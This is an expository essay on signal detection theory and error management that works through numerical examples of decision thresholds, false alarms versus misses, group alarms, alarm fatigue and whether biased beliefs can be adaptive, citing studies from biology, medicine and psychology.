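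The distance between the peaks in standard deviations, called d′ ("d prime"), measures discrimination. The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and the person acts whenever the evidence falls to the right of it. Lowering the threshold moves the line to the left, while better discrimination moves the curves apart.

Wixted shows why the percentage of correct answers can't separate discrimination from threshold. Two people study some faces, then try to pick them out from new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new ones. Their memories are equally good, with a d′ of about 2 for both, but the second person says more readily that a face is familiar. This lowers their score to 74% correct, compared with 84% for the first person.

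### A worked case

Suppose a threat is present in 10% of cases, the curves are 1.5 standard deviations apart, a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 20. With curves that far apart, someone shown one threat and one harmless case would pick out the threat about 86% of the time, so the evidence is useful but far from conclusive.

Put the peak of the harmless curve at 0 and the peak of the threat curve at 1.5. If x is the strength of the evidence, its likelihood ratio is

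e^(1.5x − 1.125)

Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should treat them as equally bad, and act when the likelihood ratio is above 9. That puts the line at x = 2.21. Someone who wants to do the least harm should act when it is above 9/20, or 0.45, which puts the line at x = 0.22. In 1,000 cases, 100 of them real threats, the results are as follows:

| Policy | Acts when the chance of a threat exceeds | False alarms | Misses | Share of cases wrong | Average cost |
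|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | – | 0 | 100 | 10% | 2.00 |
| Make the fewest errors | 50% | 12 | 76 | 9% | 1.54 |
| Act when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 | 10% | 204 | 23 | 23% | 0.66 |
| Do the least harm | 4.8% | 372 | 10 | 38% | 0.57 |
| Always act | – | 900 | 0 | 90% | 0.90 |

The policy with the fewest errors is a poor one because it misses 76 of the 100 threats and is barely more accurate than ignoring the evidence and never acting. The least harmful policy is wrong more than four times as often but does just over a third of the damage. It raises 462 alarms, about 80% of them false.

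Even when misses are this harmful, using the evidence is better than always acting. The least harmful policy produces 528 fewer false alarms and 10 more misses than always acting, which reduces total harm by 328 units. "Better safe than sorry" is therefore a bad guide here if it means responding to everything.

The middle policy in the table, which Haselton and Nettle call unbiased, gets most of the available savings without requiring anyone to calculate costs. This is partly luck, because with threats in one case out of ten, it acts when the probability of a threat reaches 10%, as though a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm.

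A person facing a real threat is unlikely to know that z is exactly 20, but a rough estimate is good enough. Someone who thought z was 10 would set the threshold too high and lose an average of 0.64 units per case, and someone who thought it was 40 would set it too low and lose 0.62. Both losses are close to the minimum of 0.57, while ignoring the asymmetry raises the loss to 1.54.

The worked case also qualifies the point about small asymmetries. The required probability falls mainly while z is small, but the number of alarms keeps rising as z grows, because weak evidence is so common. Each doubling of z moves the line by the same distance, about 0.46 standard deviations. With the line in the best place, there would be 36 alarms per 1,000 cases if z were 1, 147 if it were 4 and 450 if it were 19.

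Running the calculation backwards from a threshold shows what it implies about the relative harm of the two errors. Swets and colleagues imagine two radiologists who are equally skilled at reading mammograms. One orders further tests when the chance of cancer is above 5%, which catches 80% of cancers and alarms 20% of healthy women. The other orders them above 2%, which catches 95% and alarms 50%. Suppose 100 of every 2,000 women have cancer. The lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and alarms 570 more healthy women, or 38 for each extra cancer. Anyone who prefers it has to think that missing a cancer is more than 38 times as bad as alarming a healthy woman. People who agree on how to read a mammogram can still disagree about that, because they weigh the harms differently.

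### The smoke detector principle

Randolph Nesse calls this reasoning, as applied to the body's defences, the smoke detector principle. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that at first he didn't believe the calculations of how far false alarms should outnumber responses to real danger.

In Nesse's lion example, running burns 100 calories whether or not the lion is real. A miss loses 10,000 calories, which is 9,900 more than running, and a false alarm burns 100 more than staying. So z is 9,900/100, or 99, and the threshold is exactly 1%.

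This assumes that running gives complete protection. Nesse (2004) states the rule more generally in *What's Your Law?*: a defence is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If running prevented only half the harm from an attack, the animal should run when the chance of a lion was above 2%.

Nesse concludes from the 1% threshold that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but 99% is the highest that share could be. It applies only to noises with exactly a 1% chance of being a lion. The animal also runs when a lion is more likely, and those responses are false alarms less often. The rarer lions are, the closer the overall share is to 99%. With Nesse's costs and the curves from the worked case, it is 88% if lions make one noise in ten, 97% if they make one in a hundred, and 98% if they make one in a thousand.

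Nesse is more careful in an earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). He gives the example of a panicked flight that uses 300 kilocalories and prevents harm worth 300,000, and says that 999 of 1,000 flights "at this response threshold" will be false alarms. He then calculates the share of all alarms that are false, assuming that the curves for signs of real danger and for harmless signs are two standard deviations apart. When half of the signs come from real danger and an attack does ten times as much harm as fleeing, he gets 37%. (The correct figure is about 35%. Nesse divides by 11, but the paper's own table of costs gives 9.) When the attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the share is only 50%, because the animal flees from almost everything and half of it is dangerous. If the harm stays at 1,000 times but only a tenth of the signs come from real danger,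 the share rises to 89%.

These figures matter to doctors because a false alarm is poor evidence that the alarm is faulty. Even a healthy system would sometimes cause a panic attack when there is no danger nearby. Nesse argues that drugs can often suppress coughing, fever or anxiety safely because these responses are often false alarms. Sometimes the response is needed, though, and suppressing it does serious harm, as when a patient gets pneumonia after surgery because a drug stopped them coughing. To show that a particular person's alarm is too sensitive, a doctor would need to know how common the danger is, how good the evidence is and how much each error harms that person.

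Real smoke alarms fit the principle reasonably well. The CPSC, the American consumer safety regulator, reports that most activations are unrelated to a fire. Johnson and colleagues say that manufacturers set alarms to go off over burnt toast because only then can they be sure of detecting every real fire. That claim goes further than the rule, since the least harmful policy in the worked case still misses 10 threats in 100. When the curves overlap everywhere, an alarm would have to ring constantly to miss nothing.

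False alarms can also do more harm than they seem to. The CPSC notes that people sometimes disable an alarm that keeps bothering them, which leaves it useless in a real fire. An estimate of F should include that risk as well as the interrupted breakfast. The simple rule has trouble with such effects because it assumes there will be only one decision, as Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) point out in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*.

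A serious danger doesn't justify every precaution. Many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although Nesse puts the chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a given day at less than 1 in 100,000. For the ban to be worthwhile at that probability, a blocked hydrant during a fire would have to do more than 100,000 times as much harm as losing a parking space for a day. Nesse suspects that it does less harm than that, and that towns would be safer if they put parking meters beside hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

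### When a false alarm is the worse error

The derivation also holds when z is less than 1. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, z is 1/4 and the threshold is 80%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. The rule then favours misses, so it can be best not to act even when the thing is probably there.

Haselton and Nettle give the example of a woman judging whether a man will stay and help to raise a child. They assume that 60% of men would stay. Wrongly doubting a man who would have stayed costs her 5 units, and they vary the cost of wrongly trusting one who leaves from 1 to 50. If that cost is 30, z is 5/30, or 1/6, and she should count on him only if the chance that he will stay is above about 86%. The odds that he will stay start at 3 to 2, so she needs evidence four times as likely to come from a man who would stay as from one who would leave. This high threshold already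 protects her, so whether she should also believe that he is less reliable than the evidence suggests is a separate question.

Which error counts as the false alarm depends on how someone puts the question. If the woman asks whether the man will leave, wrongly trusting him becomes a miss, z becomes 6 and the threshold becomes 14%. Her behaviour stays the same, because a 14% chance that he will leave is an 86% chance that he will stay. A psychologist could correctly describe her either as biased towards misses about commitment or as biased towards false alarms about desertion.

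## How better senses, groups and repeated alarms change the best threshold

The worked case, in which the least harmful policy produced 372 false alarms per 1,000 cases, assumed a lone individual who couldn't improve the evidence and decided only once. Animals and people can often sharpen their senses, watch what others do, or meet the same danger again, and any of these can change how many false alarms are worth accepting.

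### Paying for better senses

*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) treats both an animal's threshold and its ability to tell signals apart as traits that evolve. Its main example is a jellyfish that swims away when touched. Better touch receptors distinguish predators from harmless bumps more clearly, but they use energy even when no predator comes.

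Let m be the harm of a miss multiplied by the share of cases with a threat, f the harm of a false alarm multiplied by the share without one, and k the price of one unit of discrimination (d′). The best design in their model is then

discrimination = D(m) + D(f)

bias = ½ × [D(f) − D(m)]

where D(c) = √(2 × ln(c / (2.507 × k)))

The bias is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two peaks, and a negative bias means that the animal flees on weaker evidence. Keener senses reduce both kinds of error, so the best level of discrimination depends on the sum of the harms from the two errors. Shifting the bias reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best bias depends on the difference between those harms. A deadlier predator makes failing to flee more harmful, which favours both keener senses and a stronger bias, so the animal flees from many cues that are more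 typical of harmless events. For a mosquito, the more harmful error is missing a meal, and Turner and colleagues think the same reasoning may explain why mosquitoes that specialise in humans are good at detecting human odours and very quick to attack when they smell one.

Adding half the discrimination to the bias gives the position of the threshold, measured from the harmless peak. The answer is simply D(f), which doesn't depend on the harm of a miss. So in this model, a deadlier predator leads to better senses but no more false alarms. The worked case shows this if each unit of d′ costs 0.1 units per case:

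| Harm of a miss | Senses | d′ | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Misses per 10,000 cases | Average cost, including senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Best for this harm | 3.6 | 494 | 21 | 0.45 |
| 200 | Unchanged | 3.6 | 1,504 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 200 | Best for this harm | 4.6 | 494 | 2 | 0.54 |

If misses become ten times as harmful and the animal keeps its old senses, it has to triple its false alarms. If it can also improve its senses, the number of false alarms returns to its original level. The simple rule therefore overstates the best number of false alarms when higher stakes make better evidence worth gathering. Turner and colleagues write that animals facing a deadly predator "programmatically flee", which seems too strong given their own equations. But the exact return to the original level depends on bell-shaped curves and on each unit of discrimination using the same amount of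 resources, and it applies only when a predator becomes deadlier. If predators become more common, f falls and the best false-alarm rate rises.

Senses that use a lot of resources have the opposite effect. An animal can do without information by always behaving as if a predator were there, like a jellyfish that never stops swimming briskly. In the worked example, such an animal loses 0.90 per case. Suppose each unit of d′ adds 0.2 to the loss. When a miss does 20 units of harm, an animal with the optimal d′ loses 0.77, so the senses are worth having. When a miss does 200, it loses 0.95, and always fleeing is better.

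Using information is better than always fleeing when

f × (share of harmless cases it correctly ignores) − m × (share of threats it misses) > k × d′

A population's history also matters. When Turner and colleagues simulate predators suddenly becoming deadlier, populations that have already evolved good enough senses improve them further, while the others stop using information and go back to fleeing all the time. Bias matters most when senses first evolve, because an animal with poor receptors can do better than one with none if it mostly avoids the more harmful error.

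### Deciding in groups

Companions can also provide better evidence. In *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022) simulated groups of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 individuals deciding whether a threat was present. Each individual first gathered some evidence alone, then could decide early or wait. While it waited, the choices of those who had already decided swayed it towards the majority. Three traits evolved over 1,000 generations: an initial lean towards "threat", the amount of evidence needed to decide, and the influence of other members' choices. The penalty for a miss was one, two or four times the penalty for a false alarm.

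When all members shared the group's average payoff, lone individuals and small groups evolved a bias towards deciding "threat" as missed threats became more harmful, but large groups did not. In groups of all sizes, individuals evolved to copy whoever decided first. This worked well because the best-informed individuals started closest to a decision and so tended to decide early. However, a few early false alarms could spread to the rest of the group.

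As a simplified case, suppose that any alarm sets off the whole group and that each member independently raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless occasions. A group of five will then flee needlessly 23% of the time, and a group of fifty 92% of the time. To keep the larger group's rate at 5%, each member's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. A large group can still detect threats when its members are that slow to raise the alarm, because a threat goes unnoticed only if they all miss it. The simple rule therefore overstates the best number of false alarms if each member of a large group applies it separately and the others copy any alarm.

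Individuals in a group may still have reason to lean towards "threat". When Tump and colleagues rewarded individuals only for their own choices, a stronger lean evolved at every group size. It protected each individual from misses but gave the others less accurate information. These individuals also waited longer for others to decide, and large groups of them did substantially worse than large cooperative groups. Tump and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen in crowds after terrorist attacks. In Chicago after 9/11, people in a club mistook pepper spray for poison gas, and 21 died in the panic. This may be an example, but one disaster can't show that people had lowered their thresholds.

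The asymmetry in these simulations was milder than the ratio of four suggests. That ratio compares only the penalties, which were 1.6 for a miss and 0.4 for a false alarm. A correct decision earned 1, so a miss was 2.6 worse than the right action and a false alarm was 1.4 worse, a ratio of about 1.9. The simulations therefore don't show that a herd of fifty should be unbiased when watching for lions, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

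They also assume that the first to decide is usually the best informed. In an experiment with pairs of people, *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* found that the person who needed less evidence tended to decide first, which limited the pair's accuracy. Tump and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments didn't find people simply copying the first decider.

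A group can also correct for members that often raise false alarms by responding only when enough members raise the alarm. Suppose each member decides independently and raises the alarm 90% of the time when there is a threat and 40% of the time when there isn't. A large group that responds only when at least two thirds of its members raise the alarm will rarely miss a threat or respond when there is none. Tump and colleagues describe earlier work showing that the best quorum lies between the members' rates of true and false alarms.

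Honeybees have a similar safeguard. *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation* models a colony in which few bees sting at the first disturbance, but more sting as alarm pheromone builds up. When false alarms were more common in the model, bees were less likely to sting at first, but their maximum probability of stinging stayed about the same.

### When danger lasts

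Fleeing uses energy, which an animal has to regain by feeding later, perhaps with the same predators nearby. *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions* (McNamara and Trimmer, 2019) models an animal that must build up reserves before it can breed. At each step it either feeds and gains one unit or runs and loses one. Feeding when a predator is present is fatal.

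Let θ be the animal's chance of ever getting one unit ahead of where it is now. If it runs, it will need to gain two units instead of one, and its chance of doing so is θ². So

θ = b + a × θ²

where b is the chance that it feeds and survives this step, and a is the chance that it runs and survives. An animal that feeds safely gets its unit for certain. One that runs needlessly still has a chance of θ², so a false alarm loses it 1 − θ². A miss loses it θ², which is everything it would have had by running. The error-cost ratio is therefore

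z = θ² / (1 − θ²)

More danger lowers θ and therefore z. Suppose the signal curves are two standard deviations apart and only predators can kill the animal. With a predator present 5% of the time, θ² is about 98%, z is 48, and the animal does best by fleeing from 30% of harmless signals. With a predator present 20% of the time, θ² is 87%, z is 6.5, and the best rate falls to 22%. Assuming that z was still 48 would give a rate of 60%. The simple rule overstates the best false-alarm rate here because more frequent danger makes lost reserves harder to regain.

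McNamara and Trimmer point out that the formula for the threshold is still correct if the user recalculates the costs whenever the level of danger changes. The usual advice to be warier when predators are common also still applies if fleeing doesn't reduce reserves, or if the danger will soon pass and the animal can feed later. Trimmer and colleagues found that when disease or accidents could also kill the animal, it did best by first becoming warier and then bolder as predators went from rare to common.

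Trimmer and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which cichlid fish used to high risk reacted less to alarm cues than fish used to low risk, though they describe the overall evidence as somewhat mixed. In *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, Biegler and Brandtzæg (2024) argue that the best bias can also reverse when the payoffs change during a single decision.

### Losing trust in alarms

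An alarm meant to warn other people helps only if they heed it. With the senses and costs of the original worked case, the least harmful threshold saved 1.43 units per case compared with never acting. The higher threshold, at a likelihood ratio of 1, saved 1.34 units and produced just over half as many false alarms. These savings assume that everybody responds to every alarm, and they shrink in proportion if people ignore some alarms at random. The more sensitive alarm therefore loses its advantage if its extra false alarms make people heed it just over 6% less often.

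It is less clear how much false alarms reduce trust. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students looked for faulty products, first alone and then with an automated adviser that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.3 for the better adviser and 2.25 for the worse one, and students also followed the better one more. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared of 0.32, meaning that the adviser's quality accounted for 32% of the variation that the other experimental factors didn't explain. However, the worse adviser made more misses as well as more false alarms, so the experiment can't show which error reduced trust. Students also followed the worse adviser enough that they did worse than they had alone.

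Studies disagree about whether false alarms make drivers less likely to heed warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which warnings sometimes missed hazards and sometimes sounded without one. Drivers ignored the warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. Earlier simulator studies had found that false alarms made drivers comply less. Others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

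*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts. It found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. In some of the studies, staff ignored alarms or switched them off. The negative effects also include interruptions and extra work, so the count of 30 doesn't measure how often staff lost trust.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports that about 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms and that few studies have examined how the public responds to them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared casualties in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios, after earlier research had found little evidence of an effect. It found that more false alarms significantly increased deaths and injuries, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing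 more storms, giving shorter notice*. The Monitor also reports that the National Weather Service found many residents of Joplin, Missouri, had become complacent about sirens before the deadly tornado of 2011. These findings are suggestive, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties, and the Joplin conclusion came after the disaster. In Carnation, a town whose siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real.

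It can be reasonable either to ignore or to heed an alarm that is often false. If a quarter of tornado warnings are correct, someone should shelter when failing to shelter from a real tornado is more than three times as harmful as sheltering needlessly. But a warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the area it covers, so the risk to any one household is much lower than a quarter, and the harm ratio needed to justify sheltering is much higher.

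Animals have a similar problem when they overhear other species' alarm calls. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) concludes that a listener gains most from callers that are about as vulnerable as itself to the same predators. Such callers can make more errors in total than the most accurate callers, but fewer of the errors that harm the listener most. Hornbills, for example, respond to monkeys' calls about crowned eagles, which eat hornbills, but not to their calls about leopards, which rarely do. Pied babblers tolerate drongos that sometimes give false alarms to steal their food, because the drongos' genuine warnings are useful. The paper explains which calls are worth heeding, but it doesn't measure how quickly an individual animal loses trust in a caller.

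### Avoidance and learning

Avoiding a supposed danger can also prevent someone from learning that it was harmless. Suppose a forager finds an unfamiliar kind of fruit and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is poisonous. Passing up good fruit loses 1 unit, and eating poisonous fruit loses 9 through illness. The expected loss is 0.8 from avoiding the fruit and 1.8 from eating it, so under the simple rule the forager should avoid it.

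Suppose the fruit is available every day, and one taste would settle whether it is poisonous. Tasting still has an expected loss of 1.8, but after that the forager will always choose correctly. Avoiding the fruit loses an average of 0.8 every day, so tasting is better if the fruit will be available for at least three days. Over a hundred days, avoidance loses an average of 80 units. The simple rule overstates the best number of false alarms when the same choice will come up again, the forager can survive a mistake, and taking the risk is the only way to learn. If the fruit could kill, a miss would also deprive the forager of all its future meals, and caution could again be better. Tasting may be unnecessary if the forager can watch others eat the fruit.

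This kind of learning corrects only some mistakes. A forager that wrongly thinks a poisonous fruit is safe will eat it and find out, while one that wrongly thinks a safe fruit is poisonous will avoid it and remain wrong. If fifty foragers start with each mistake, after a while only the fifty that avoid the safe fruit may still be wrong. A surplus of mistaken fears is therefore weak evidence that natural selection favoured them, because learning can produce that surplus from evenly balanced errors.

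The experiment with the automated adviser suggests how much feedback can matter. Wiczorek and Meyer told half the students after each decision whether they had been right. Among those with the better adviser, students who received feedback reached a d′ of 2.5, close to the adviser's own 2.6. Those without feedback reached 2.0, not significantly better than students had done alone. The experimenters controlled the feedback, so the result doesn't directly test what happens when people lose it through avoidance.

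Even with experience, a fear can reasonably fade slowly. *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish* argues that continued fear is a wasteful false positive once a dangerous place has become safe. But prey that have met danger several times should expect it to return, so for them a quiet period is only weak evidence of safety.

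## Biased belief or cautious action

Every threshold calculated so far depends on the person or animal judging the chance of danger correctly. If missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to act on slight evidence, but not to believe anything false. This is the central objection to the asymmetry argument's ambitious conclusion, that believing in something that probably isn't there can be beneficial.

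### A low threshold is enough

McKay and Efferson illustrate the objection with a man who approaches women in a bar. He knows that only 2% of them would welcome it. But he minds a missed chance so much more than a rejection that he will approach any woman whose chance of saying yes is above 1%. He therefore approaches everyone and fails 98% of the time. He believes nothing false, though an onlooker might think he overestimates his appeal. His choice is also a good one given his preferences, because a 1% threshold means that a missed chance is 99 times as bad for him as a rejection. If he meets 100 women and each rejection counts as a loss of one unit, approaching them all loses him 98 units, while approaching none would lose him 198 through missed chances.

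Real people choose less consistently than this. McKay and Efferson also consider someone whose choices only tend to follow the expected payoffs, and calculate how strong a belief this person needs to act on it at least 90% of the time. In their example, the inconsistency multiplies every threshold by about 1.7. The person needs a belief of 87% if the two errors are equally bad, 35% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 8% if it is twenty times as bad. So even someone who chooses inconsistently but has accurate beliefs will regularly act on things that are probably false.

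If error management theory is only the claim that people should favour the less harmful error, it follows directly from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. McKay and Efferson think the theory is new only if it includes the claim that selection can favour distorted beliefs because of the behaviour they produce.

### Three routes to the same behaviour

Suppose the man used to hold back and now approaches women more often. McKay and Efferson describe three changes in his mind that could explain it. He may have become more hopeful about his chances. He may have come to think that a missed chance is worse than he used to believe. Or he may have become more confident that he is in the kind of setting where a missed chance is worse than a rejection at all. (At an awards ceremony, say, a public rejection might be just as bad.)

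Let p be his belief that a woman would welcome him, z the error-cost ratio in settings where the costs are unequal, and q his belief that he is in such a setting. In other settings the ratio is 1, so on average it is 1 + q(z − 1). Putting that average into the threshold rule gives:

approach when p > 1 / (2 + q(z − 1))

In this invented example, he starts by holding back:

| Change | p | z | q | Threshold | Result |
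|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 | 50% | 15.4% | Holds back |
| More hopeful | 16% | 10 | 50% | 15.4% | Approaches |
| Minds a missed chance more | 10% | 18 | 50% | 9.5% | Approaches |
| Surer that the costs are unequal | 10% | 10 | 90% | 9.9% | Approaches |
| Less hopeful, but the other two rise | 8% | 13 | 90% | 7.8% | Approaches |

In the last row, he approaches women even though he has become less hopeful. Infinitely many combinations of values would have the same effect, and any of the new values could be accurate or distorted. Someone who only watches him can't tell which values changed, let alone whether he now believes something false.

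To detect a distorted belief, researchers need a task in which people who hold it would choose differently from people with an accurate belief. In a 2009 experiment, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit and other resources on a computer and predict after each result whether the next would be a hit or a miss. Wrongly predicting a hit was as bad as wrongly predicting a miss, so a guess of "hit" should have meant that the person thought a hit at least as likely as a miss. People guessed as if hits came in streaks, although the sequence was equivalent to tossing a coin. But McKay and Efferson point out that every way of guessing coin tosses does equally well, so someone who knew there were no streaks would have lost nothing by guessing as if there were.

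They suggest telling people in advance that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. After two hits, only 48 of the remaining 98 results are hits, so someone with accurate beliefs should guess "miss", but the gain is small because a miss is only slightly more likely. They also suggest alternating between two coins, one biased towards heads and one towards tails. If the first lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20%, the same result comes up twice in a row only 32% of the time. People who kept expecting streaks would be wrong about two thirds of the time, which would be much better evidence of a distorted belief.

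### One belief, several decisions

An exaggerated belief that is harmless in one decision can do damage in another, as it did at the waterhole during the drought. Setting a separate threshold for each decision avoids this. Suppose a farmer beside a river must decide before the wet season whether to move the animals uphill, whether to leave the low field unplanted, and whether to sell the house cheaply. The true chance of a flood is 10%. The table gives the average loss for three versions of the farmer, again with invented numbers.

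| Precaution | Loss if needless | Extra loss if omitted before a flood | Believes 10%, acts only above 50% | Believes 60% | Believes 10%, sets the best threshold for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the animals | 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave the field unplanted | 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Sell the house | 30 | 30 | 3.0 | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 5.8 | 31.5 | 4.7 |

A farmer who acts only on what is probably true leaves the animals by the river. Exaggerating the chance of a flood to 60% leads the farmer to move them, which saves 1.1 units on average. But the same belief also leads the farmer to leave a good field unplanted and sell a good house, losing 26.8 units compared with planting and staying. Lowering the threshold for moving the animals saves the same 1.1 units without affecting the other decisions.

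The exaggeration would be worthwhile if the farmer had to decide about the animals at least 25 times for every time the other two decisions came up. It would also be harmless if it affected only the decision about the animals, as a sudden urge to get them uphill might. But a "belief" that influences only one decision is very hard to distinguish from a low threshold for acting. A distorted belief is therefore clearest when someone also reasons and plans from the falsehood, which is also when it is most likely to do damage.

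### When accuracy is out of reach

Defenders of useful false beliefs can reply that the farmer's best option may not be available to a real mind. McKay and Efferson accept this reply and consider it essential to the theory. One of their examples is judging when an approaching object will arrive. Haselton and Nettle argue that it is better to expect the object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson answer that it is better still to estimate the time correctly and then decide separately how early to get ready. But if something prevents a mind from estimating correctly, so that its estimates are all somewhat early or all somewhat late, early estimates are usually safer. Selection could then favour the distortion that produces them.

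One such constraint is limited time and processing power, which Johnson and colleagues say makes a standing bias useful. But a fixed low threshold for acting saves just as much of both. An animal that runs from every rustle doesn't have to calculate anything or believe that a predator is there.

Johnson and colleagues also give two reasons why a distorted belief might have evolved even if a low threshold would have worked better. It might have been easier to evolve from existing mental machinery. Or it might have been the best solution within reach, if every route to a better one passed through forms that survived less well. Both reasons depend on which variations happened to arise in the distant past, and this is very hard to find out.

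They also cite evidence that people fall well short of the Bayesian benchmark, which shows that constraints of some kind exist. But a mind that can't be accurate might err in either direction, or in no consistent direction, so the evidence doesn't show that its errors favour the less harmful mistake.

The constraint argument is also hard to reconcile with the view, popular among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of many specialised systems. If one general-purpose system handles both snakes and courtship, improving its judgement of one might worsen its judgement of the other, so some inaccuracy could be the best compromise. But McKay and Efferson point out that selection should be able to improve separate systems independently. They suggest that the brain circuits needed for accurate inference might use too many resources, but leave that question to others.

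Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) give a similar assessment in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguishing cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are suboptimal. They find crucial gaps in recent proposals that selection favours overestimating one's chances in a conflict or deceiving oneself to deceive others. They think a proper theory may have to explain how the mechanisms behind behaviour constrain it and how those constraints evolved. This seems right, because a theorist who can assume a constraint without explaining it can make almost any false belief look adaptive. The same problem arises when theorists can choose afterwards how much effort thinking takes, which lets them make almost any mistake look optimal.

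### Guessing red or blue

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the effect of present costs from that of an evolved distortion. In an experiment with 670 people in Zurich, someone rolled a die out of sight to set the group's state, with a one in three chance of red and a two in three chance of blue. The others then took turns guessing the state, each after privately seeing a signal that was right 60% of the time.

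In the version with equal costs, a correct guess earned 3 francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the version with unequal costs, these amounts doubled to 6 francs if the state was red. Wrongly guessing blue was then 12 francs worse than the correct answer, while wrongly guessing red was 6 francs worse. This moderate asymmetry raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%.

Accurate beliefs can account for most of that increase. The chance of red is 43% after a red signal and 25% after a blue one. When the errors are equally bad, the threshold for guessing red is 50%, so someone who wants to earn as much as possible on average should always guess blue. When missing red is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33%, and the same person should guess red after every red signal. Red signals come up about 47% of the time, so people relying only on their own signals should have gone from never guessing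 red to guessing it about 47% of the time. They guessed red somewhat more than this in both versions, but the increase was close to what accurate beliefs would produce. The experiment recorded guesses rather than beliefs, so it doesn't prove that their beliefs were accurate.

One proposed evolved bias is to detect agents too readily. To test for it, Efferson and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions. Some people read that their income would rise or fall. Others read, for the red state only, that "we" would reward or punish them. The researchers hoped this would make people sense an unseen agent behind the red state and guess red more often. The wording had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence against the bias because a few words on a screen may not have activated it.

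A mild distortion might be hard to detect anyway, according to the model that accompanies the experiment. In the model, people unknowingly misread some signals of safety as signals of danger. Suppose there is no danger and signals are right 60% of the time, so 60 of every 100 indicate safety. If people misread at least 20 of those 60, their belief in the danger grows on average, whatever they believed at first. If they misread fewer, beliefs that start far from the truth tend to move towards it but never reach it. Efferson and colleagues conclude that researchers are most likely to find a distortion when people's beliefs start out nearly accurate.

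Copying can also lead whole groups into error without any distortion. In sessions where people could see all the earlier guesses, they were more likely to guess red if more of the others had done so. Seeing those guesses made little difference when the costs were equal, because nearly everyone guessed blue. When the costs were unequal, it didn't reliably change the average number of red guesses, but it made people within a group more alike and the groups more different from one another, and some groups settled on the wrong colour.

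Early chance events matter most when costs and probabilities balance, as they did here, with red half as likely as blue but twice as harmful to miss. Suppose the first two people both see red signals and guess red. The third person can infer what they saw, which raises the chance of red to 53%. If the third person then sees a blue signal, the chance falls only to 43%, still above the 33% threshold, so they should guess red whatever they see. Everyone after that is in the same position and should also guess red. When the state is blue, the first two signals will both be red 16% of the time, and everyone in a perfectly rational group will then guess wrong. Real people are less consistent, which gives a group more chances to recover. Still, a whole community may share a mistake because its members copied each other sensibly, even if they process evidence well.

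### Thresholds that move too little

The red and blue experiment is a poor measure of how far people lower their thresholds. Anyone with a threshold below 43% would guess red after a red signal, and an error-cost ratio of only 1.4 brings the threshold that low. Tasks with many grades of evidence can measure the change more precisely.

For these tasks, *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (2021) gives a formula for the ideal threshold, which lies ln(β)/d′ standard deviations from the midpoint between the two curves. Here β is the likelihood ratio at which a person should switch from one answer to the other. If the two answers are equally likely to be right but one earns three times as much, β is 3. With a d′ of 1.6, the threshold should be about 0.69 standard deviations from the midpoint.

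Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, tested 319 people online. Two squares appeared for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and people said which had more. In one task, a correct answer sometimes earned 3 points on one side and 1 on the other. In another, people were sometimes told that one side was three times as likely to be right. Someone maximising their points should respond equally strongly to both kinds of information.

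People responded much less to differences in reward than to differences in probability. When the rewards differed, the typical threshold moved 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations, roughly a third of the ideal 0.67 to 0.74. When the probabilities differed, it moved 0.55 to 0.75, roughly three quarters of the ideal 0.76 to 0.95. In the reward task, people behaved as if the better-paid answer earned about one and a half times as much as the other, when it actually earned three times as much.

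Caring about being right could explain this. For someone with a d′ of 1.6, the choice in the reward task looks like this:

| Threshold | Correct answers | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79% | 1.58 |
| About where people set it (0.23) | 78% | 1.63 |
| Ideal for earning points (0.69) | 74% | 1.67 |

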